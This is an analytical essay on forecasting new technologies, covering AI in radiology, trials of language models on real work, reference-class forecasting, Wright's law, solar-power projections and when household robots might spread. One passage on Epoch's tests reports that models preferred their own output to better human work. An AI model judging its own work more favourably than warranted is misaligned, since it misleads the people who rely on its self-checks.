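Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast. National figures also point to strong demand. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. An American who graduated from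 medical school in 2017 and chose radiology despite Hinton's forecast would have finished training in about 2022 and entered a profession short of staff.

Hinton was closer to the truth about what AI could do. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 80,000 women, radiologists who used AI did 44% fewer readings of scans and found at least as many cancers. Two radiologists normally check each scan, but the AI sorted out the low-risk ones for only one to check, so a radiologist still read every scan.

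Hinton wrongly assumed that an AI that could read scans could do a radiologist's whole job. According to a study Mousa cites, radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and supervise trainees. An AI that halved the reading time would free about 18% of a radiologist's day, which hospitals can easily fill with more scans. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast. If we read his advice as a prediction that hospitals would need fewer radiologists by 2021, the delay ratio is already at least 2.

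### From tests to real work

The same gap between a task and a job now applies to general-purpose models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the management scholar Ethan Mollick says he thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks.

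The research group Epoch AI tested the newest models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not reflect a difference that mattered a great deal in practice.

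The models mostly fell short in judgement. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in an agent that has to check itself. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch is a small organisation with an unusual kind of work, so the scores may not apply to an insurance office. But its tasks involve reading, calculating and writing at a computer, which should suit these models better than most jobs.

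A company can also hand much of a job to AI and find that the remaining work limits how fast the job gets done. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

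Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, sounded more positive in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. AI may have helped DeepMind release models more often without making capability rise faster, or the benefits may have grown since the company collected its data. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements and its conclusion doesn't promote the product.

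Anthropic reports larger gains. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools, although people may adopt tools when they have more to do. Anthropic sells these tools, so it has an interest in the result.

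It also reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff have built tools to monitor the agents. A person still has to decide what is worth using, so six agent hours per human hour doesn't mean seven times the output.

### Three explanations for the small effects

One explanation is that companies have yet to reorganise around AI. *AI as Normal Technology* makes this argument, which also underlies the productivity J-curve, and the shallow use in the Census and St. Louis Fed figures fits it well. Anthropic's experience fits too, since it rebuilt its work around agents and reports higher output. DeepMind's results fit less well, because it measured no significant acceleration despite having skilled staff, the best tools and strong reasons to reorganise quickly.

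Another explanation is that the models still fall short. Epoch's trial supports this directly, and it could explain DeepMind's result too, if choosing good research ideas matters more than writing code. If so, gains should jump when better models arrive, without firms having to go through a slow reorganisation first. In about a year, AI went from slowing METR's programmers down to probably speeding them up, as we would expect if the models had been the obstacle. But the programmers had also had another year to learn how to use them.

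The last is that the gains exist but are too small or too recent to show in national statistics. If every hour saved had gone into equally productive work, the 2.2% time saving that workers report would have raised output per hour by about 2.2% in three and a half years, or roughly 0.6% a year. American productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, equal to about 0.3% of GDP.

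Limited models and shallow use are the more likely reasons for the Danish result. Poor statistics cannot explain it, because Humlum and Vestergaard used individual pay records and would have detected quite small changes. Poor statistics are a more plausible explanation for 2026, since agents spread only recently and nobody has yet published a study of comparable quality on their effects. Uneven effects could also leave the average almost unchanged, for example if call centres shrank while hospitals hired more radiologists.

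## Methods for telling progress from hype

The record of earlier technologies gives forecasters a better first estimate than a close look at the new one, because researchers can test a method on cases whose outcomes they already know. Forecasters can then adjust that estimate using evidence about the new technology.

### Starting from similar projects

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called the focus on a project's own details the inside view and the comparison with similar projects the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's favourite example, a failure of his own. His team was writing a school curriculum in Israel and guessed that it would need 18 to 30 months. Someone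 then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, 3.2 to 5.3 times its estimate, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

Reference-class forecasting formalizes the way an expert recalls similar past projects. The forecaster collects data on those projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. The last step, according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), is to consider whether the new project is more or less risky than the others.

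Flyvbjerg's data show why planners need the correction. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Rail lines also carried about half the passengers planners expected. Cost forecasts were too low on average and had not improved in 70 years, whereas errors caused by poor data would fall on both sides and shrink as methods improved. Flyvbjerg blames a mixture of honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people competing for funds.

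The British government adopted his method in 2004. A planner who accepts an even chance of overspending on a railway adds 40% to the budget, and one who accepts only a one-in-five chance adds 57%. The promoters of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh had estimated £320 million, while these rules gave £357 million and £400 million. Edinburgh opened one line in 2014, combining parts of two planned routes. It cost £776 million, 42% more than the £545 million available for a longer line, so the overrun was close to the average for rail.

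Tests of the method are scarcer than data on overruns. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg cites, new students on average expected to do better than 84% of their classmates. Another group first had to think about their own and their classmates' entrance scores, and rated themselves about 20% lower. Thinking about the scores reduced overconfidence, but predicting college grades is very different from predicting when a new machine will sell.

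The hardest step is choosing the reference class, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes as "both art and science". Flyvbjerg accepts that it is even harder for unfamiliar technologies. A household robot could belong with robot vacuums, which sold in the tens of millions, or with talking robots such as Jibo, which failed. If a company promised a reliable household robot for 2029, applying the delay ratios of robotaxis, 1.6 to 4, would put its arrival between about 2031 and 2038. Robotaxis are well known partly because they were late, so this range may be too pessimistic. A careful forecaster would try several classes, include abandoned projects, and report how much the answer changes.

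Forecasters can also compare technologies by their features. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customized for each customer. Forecasters then project its costs from the past costs of technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, wind turbines and solar-thermal plants, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. Experts can apparently describe a technology more reliably than they can predict its price.

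### Extrapolating costs with Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. As a formula, Wright's law is:

cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^−b

On an experience curve with exponent b, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by a fraction 1 − 2^−b. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates b at 0.38 for solar panels, a fall of about 23% per doubling, and at 0.07 for wind turbines, a fall of about 5%.

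Researchers test such formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available up to some past year and comparing the forecast with what happened next. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two perform alike because output of most of these technologies grew at a fairly steady rate, so each doubling of output took about the same time. A more complicated formula fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it.

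Errors grow quickly with the length of the forecast. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected household solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used data on 53 technologies to work out how wide the range around a cost forecast should be. They put the chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report that actual errors closely matched expected ones in roughly 6,000 hindcasts looking up to 20 years ahead.

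Experts have done worse than models at forecasting energy costs. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked both kinds of forecast against 2019 costs. The models' middle estimates were closer for five of six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, though almost all the forecasts underestimated progress. This agrees with Fye's finding that quantitative methods are best at predicting when something will happen. Experts also tend to be overconfident, and actual values too often fall outside the ranges they give, according to *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021).

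These tests make Wright's law look more useful for new products than it is. Lafond and colleagues used the actual figures for later output in their hindcasts. Someone forecasting the price of robots in 2040 has to guess how many robots companies will have made by then, which is usually the harder question.

The tests also cover technologies that researchers had already chosen to study, most of which were getting cheaper. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Technologies that do get cheaper do so at different rates, which greatly affects a forecast. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 when its maker has built 10,000 of them. Once the maker has built 13 million, the robot would cost about $1,300 if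 its price fell as that of solar panels did, but about $12,000 if it fell as that of wind turbines did.

One part of a product can also stop getting cheaper while the rest improves. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but installation and the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen. They therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar installation has become cheaper along with the panels, so they expect solar power to reach about $8 by 2050, or $12 to $15 if deployment slows, as they think it must. As with wind, the motors and hands of household robots could easily get cheaper while repair visits and remote operators do not.

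A few years of data are not enough to tell which pattern a product will follow. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, even at the same learning rate, equally defensible versions of Wright's law give very different forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

### Solar power and the error of caution

Solar power is the best-documented case of official forecasters underestimating a physical technology. In 2018, the main scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA) had yearly solar installations falling to about 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA counted 605 gigawatts of new installations worldwide in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is nearly seven times what the scenario projected for 2035.

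Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest solar installations, then wrongly assumed that installations would stay roughly level. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, suggests that the IEA's model treated government policy as almost the only cause of growth and may have contained arbitrary limits on solar's share. He also points out that solar panels had become 20–25% cheaper with every doubling of output. Even level installations would therefore have made panels much cheaper, which should have raised demand and kept installations from staying level.

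The IEA can fairly reply that its scenarios show what would follow from certain policies and are not forecasts, but commercial forecasts were also too low. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to level off at 120–125 gigawatts through 2024, but installations passed that range in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

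Cost projections were just as cautious. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and none reached 6% a year. The actual fall was 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. A forecast made in 2010 with Wright's law came much closer than any of the models Way and colleagues examined.

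Forecasters may underestimate how fast a technology will get cheaper partly because a cautious forecast protects their reputation, whether or not it is accurate. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar has done exactly that.

The IEA's caution about solar may be right this time. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency now expects 3,600 gigawatts of new solar from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 a year, which is once again a flat forecast. But SolarPower Europe, a trade body with every reason to be hopeful, also expects installations to fall in 2026, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*. China installs more than half of the world's new panels, and Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik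 bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) says the IEA expects China's share of renewable growth to shrink because of changes in energy policy. If solar resumed its long-run growth of 37% a year, the world would install more than 1,100 gigawatts in 2027, so the next two years will test the IEA's forecast against extrapolation from past growth.

*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that small, modular products can spread faster than large plants because each purchase is cheaper and less risky. Household robots share that advantage with solar panels, but a panel has no moving parts and doesn't have to work among one family's furniture. A panel's owner also knows what a kilowatt-hour is worth, while a family may not know what a robot's help is worth until they have lived with it.

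### Questions to ask about a demonstration

Cost curves help only once there is a product to count. Before that, most public evidence about a robot comes from demonstrations, which a viewer can check with a few questions.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Did the machine act on its own? | A remote operator may be supplying the skill |
| Is the video one unbroken take? | An editor can join the best moments of many attempts |
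| Does it play at normal speed? | At ten times normal speed, a 20-minute chore takes two minutes |
| Was the place new to the machine? | Engineers can adjust a robot to one kitchen for months |
| How many times did it try? | A robot that fails 49 times in 50 can still produce a perfect video |
| Who counted the failures, and by what rule? | A company may count a run as a success although its staff stepped in |

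Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes does well on most of these. A stricter test would let outsiders choose the homes and chores and count the successes and failures. A published failure rate, such as Figure's 44%, is more informative than a flawless video because anyone can compare the next model with it.

A short run of successes doesn't show that a robot is reliable. If a robot does a chore 20 times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

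In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025), the roboticist Brooks says that after a good demonstration, a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement to become cheap and work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine of reliability. He bases this rule on his experience of building and selling robots and offers no data for it, but it can be tested. One more nine per decade means that the failure rate falls by about 21% a year, or 37% over two years. If Figure repeated its test in two years and the failure rate had fallen by much more than that, its robots would be improving faster than Brooks's rule allows.

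### Measures of real use

Once a product is on sale, the obvious measure is the number of units in customers' hands. A forecaster should exclude units held by dealers, laboratories and the maker's own affiliates, and subtract returns. Humane's shipment total was much lower after returns. Preorders are even weaker evidence, especially if deposits are refundable.

Continued use shows whether people want a product after the novelty has worn off. A good measure is the share of owners who still use it every week after six months, provided the company counts tasks and not automatic connections to its servers. By this kind of measure, Rabbit's R1 was failing while its sales still looked respectable. For businesses, repeat purchases are better evidence. A warehouse operator that buys ten robots and then a hundred bases the second order on experience with the first, whereas few households would buy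 a second robot even if they liked the first.

The number of human interventions per hour or per mile measures how much a machine still depends on people. A company can improve the figure by avoiding difficult streets or by not counting brief advice, so comparisons have to use the same conditions and the same definition of an intervention. The length of each intervention also matters, because one hour-long rescue takes as much labour as sixty one-minute answers.

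Cost per completed task combines a robot's price, reliability and need for human help in one figure. If a $20,000 robot lasts five years and attempts four chores a day, each finished chore costs about $4.90 at a 56% completion rate and $2.90 at 95%. If a remote worker who earns $20 an hour also spends 15 minutes on each attempt, those costs rise to about $13.80 and $8.10, and human help costs more than the robot. Cheaper hardware would then save the owner much less than greater autonomy would.

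Few makers of household robots publish any of these numbers. A company with good numbers has a strong reason to publish them, so if it has not done so after a year or two of sales, that is mild evidence that its numbers are poor.

### Readiness levels and public forecasts

Engineers use technology readiness levels, which NASA developed in the 1970s, to rate how far a technology has moved from an idea to a working product. The scale now runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 4, the main components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 7 it works where people will use it. At level 9, the finished system has worked in ordinary operation.

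There is some evidence that the levels predict cost growth. A 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that development costs had grown by an average of 4.8% in major weapons programmes that began with mature technologies and 34.9% in those that began with immature ones. The second group may also have been harder for other reasons, but the gap is large.

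The scale is much less useful for predicting dates, because its steps take different amounts of time. A self-driving van worked on an empty motorway in 1987, but public self-driving taxi services were still decades away. The scale also leaves out price and demand. The Segway reached level 9 but found few buyers. A single level doesn't suit a general-purpose robot either, since it might be at level 7 for picking up toys and level 3 for changing a nappy.

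A forecaster can use any of these methods more honestly by publishing a dated prediction with a probability, such as a 30% chance that 10,000 robots will be doing chores in American homes without remote control by the end of 2028. Brooks's scorecard shows that one person can keep this up for years, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* graded the forecasts of a magazine that had not graded them itself.

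Flyvbjerg argues that a better forecasting method won't help when planners mislead on purpose, because they don't want an accurate answer. He proposes that forecasters bear the financial risk of their forecasts, that independent auditors check them, and that governments consider professional and even criminal penalties for people who consistently mislead. A company selling robots could adopt a milder version by automatically refunding customers when it misses a delivery date.

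Penalizing forecasters only when a technology arrives later than predicted would bias them toward predicting distant dates. Forecasting tournaments avoid this with scoring rules that penalize misplaced confidence in either direction, and bets at fair odds do the same.

### When might one American home in ten have a robot?

Suppose companies deliver 10,000 general-purpose robots to American homes in 2027, and owners never retire one. Ten per cent of households is about 13 million. If yearly shipments grow at a rate g, the total after n years, counting 2027 as the first, is:

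total = 10,000 × [(1 + g)^n − 1] ÷ g

The total passes 13 million in 2046 at 38% growth, in 2041 at 60% and in 2037 at 100%. The middle column below gives these dates, and the other columns give the dates for a starting figure ten times smaller or larger.

| Yearly growth in shipments | 1,000 robots in 2027 | 10,000 in 2027 | 100,000 in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 2053 | 2046 | 2039 |
| 60% | 2046 | 2041 | 2036 |
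| 100% | 2040 | 2037 | 2034 |

The growth rate affects the date more than the first year's deliveries do. Doubling those deliveries to 20,000 brings the date forward by one or two years, while raising growth from 38% to 100% brings it forward by nine. Assuming that nobody retires a robot makes little difference. If every robot lasted just five years, the date in the slowest case would be less than a year later, because most of the robots would be new.

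So the estimate depends on which growth rates are realistic over ten to twenty years. The figures for solar panels, televisions and transistors come from production data in Lafond et al.

| Product | Average yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | About 80% | 38 years |
| American mobile phone subscribers | 56% | 1985–2000 |
| Electric cars sold worldwide | About 54% | 2012–2023 |
| Falcon 9 launches, cumulative | 38% | 2018–2025 |
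| Solar panels | 37% | 41 years |
| Black-and-white televisions | 10% | 21 years |

The mobile phone is a much better comparison for home robots than the transistor, because manufacturers packed ever more transistors into each chip. The number of American mobile subscribers rose about 1,200-fold in 16 years, from 92,000 at the start of 1985 to 109 million at the end of 2000. The number of home robots would have to increase 1,300-fold from the end of 2027 to reach 13 million, which would take until early 2044 at the same pace.

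Even that date assumes household robots will succeed, because every product in the table found a mass market. A full reference class would include products that did not, such as Pepper, the Segway and 3D television, so the forecast should include a substantial probability that household robots never reach one home in ten. None of the consumer machines here grew as fast as the 100% case assumes. That case would also require Americans to buy about 10 million robots in 2037, compared with the roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks they buy each year now. It is possible if AI transforms manufacturing, but anyone who forecasts it is relying on that transformation rather than on the record of earlier products.

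The Bass model suggests that early sales should change the estimate less than people might expect. If shipments doubled every year until 2030 and then grew at 38%, the estimate would move only from 2046 to 2042. Humanoid shipments have recently grown much faster than 100% a year, but few of those robots went to homes, and fast growth from a small base rarely lasts.

Evidence about whether the robots work would justify a larger change to the forecast. A forecaster should move to an earlier date if independent tests in unfamiliar homes showed failures falling by half each year, most owners still used their robots weekly after six months, and each robot needed fewer and fewer hours of remote help. High return rates for the robots, heavy discounts, a serious injury or far fewer than 10,000 deliveries in 2027 would justify a later date. New videos, company valuations and AI's successes in mathematics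 should move the date very little, because none of them shows that a robot can wash a glass without breaking it.

### What each kind of error costs

People who expect too much of a technology waste money on products that fail or arrive late, as General Motors did with Cruise and customers did with Humane's pin. Excessive hope can also harm people who never invested, for example if a city neglects its buses because it expects cheap robotaxis.

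Losses from excessive caution are harder to see because they are missed opportunities. AT&T's caution meant it later had to buy its way back into mobile phones. The sums are far larger in energy. Way and colleagues calculate that a rapid move to clean energy would save many trillions of dollars compared with staying with fossil fuels, even before counting the damage from climate change. Governments that believed the pessimistic projections had less reason to start early. Three years after Way and colleagues' study, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many solar and battery projections as too pessimistic and warned that they could steer investment towards worse technologies.

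How cautious to be depends on the decision. Suppose a care company can spend $1 million now to make its new buildings easy for robots to move around in, and would otherwise lose $5 million if useful robots arrived by 2035. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of robots arriving by then is above 20%, so it can be the right choice even if the company's managers think robots will probably be late. If preparing cost $4 million, the chance would have to exceed 80%.

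A single predicted date doesn't help managers decide whether to prepare for a new technology, because they need to know how likely it is to arrive early. They also need to consider which mistakes they could undo. Widening doorways for robots does little harm if the robots never come, but a hospital that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have needed years to make up the shortage.
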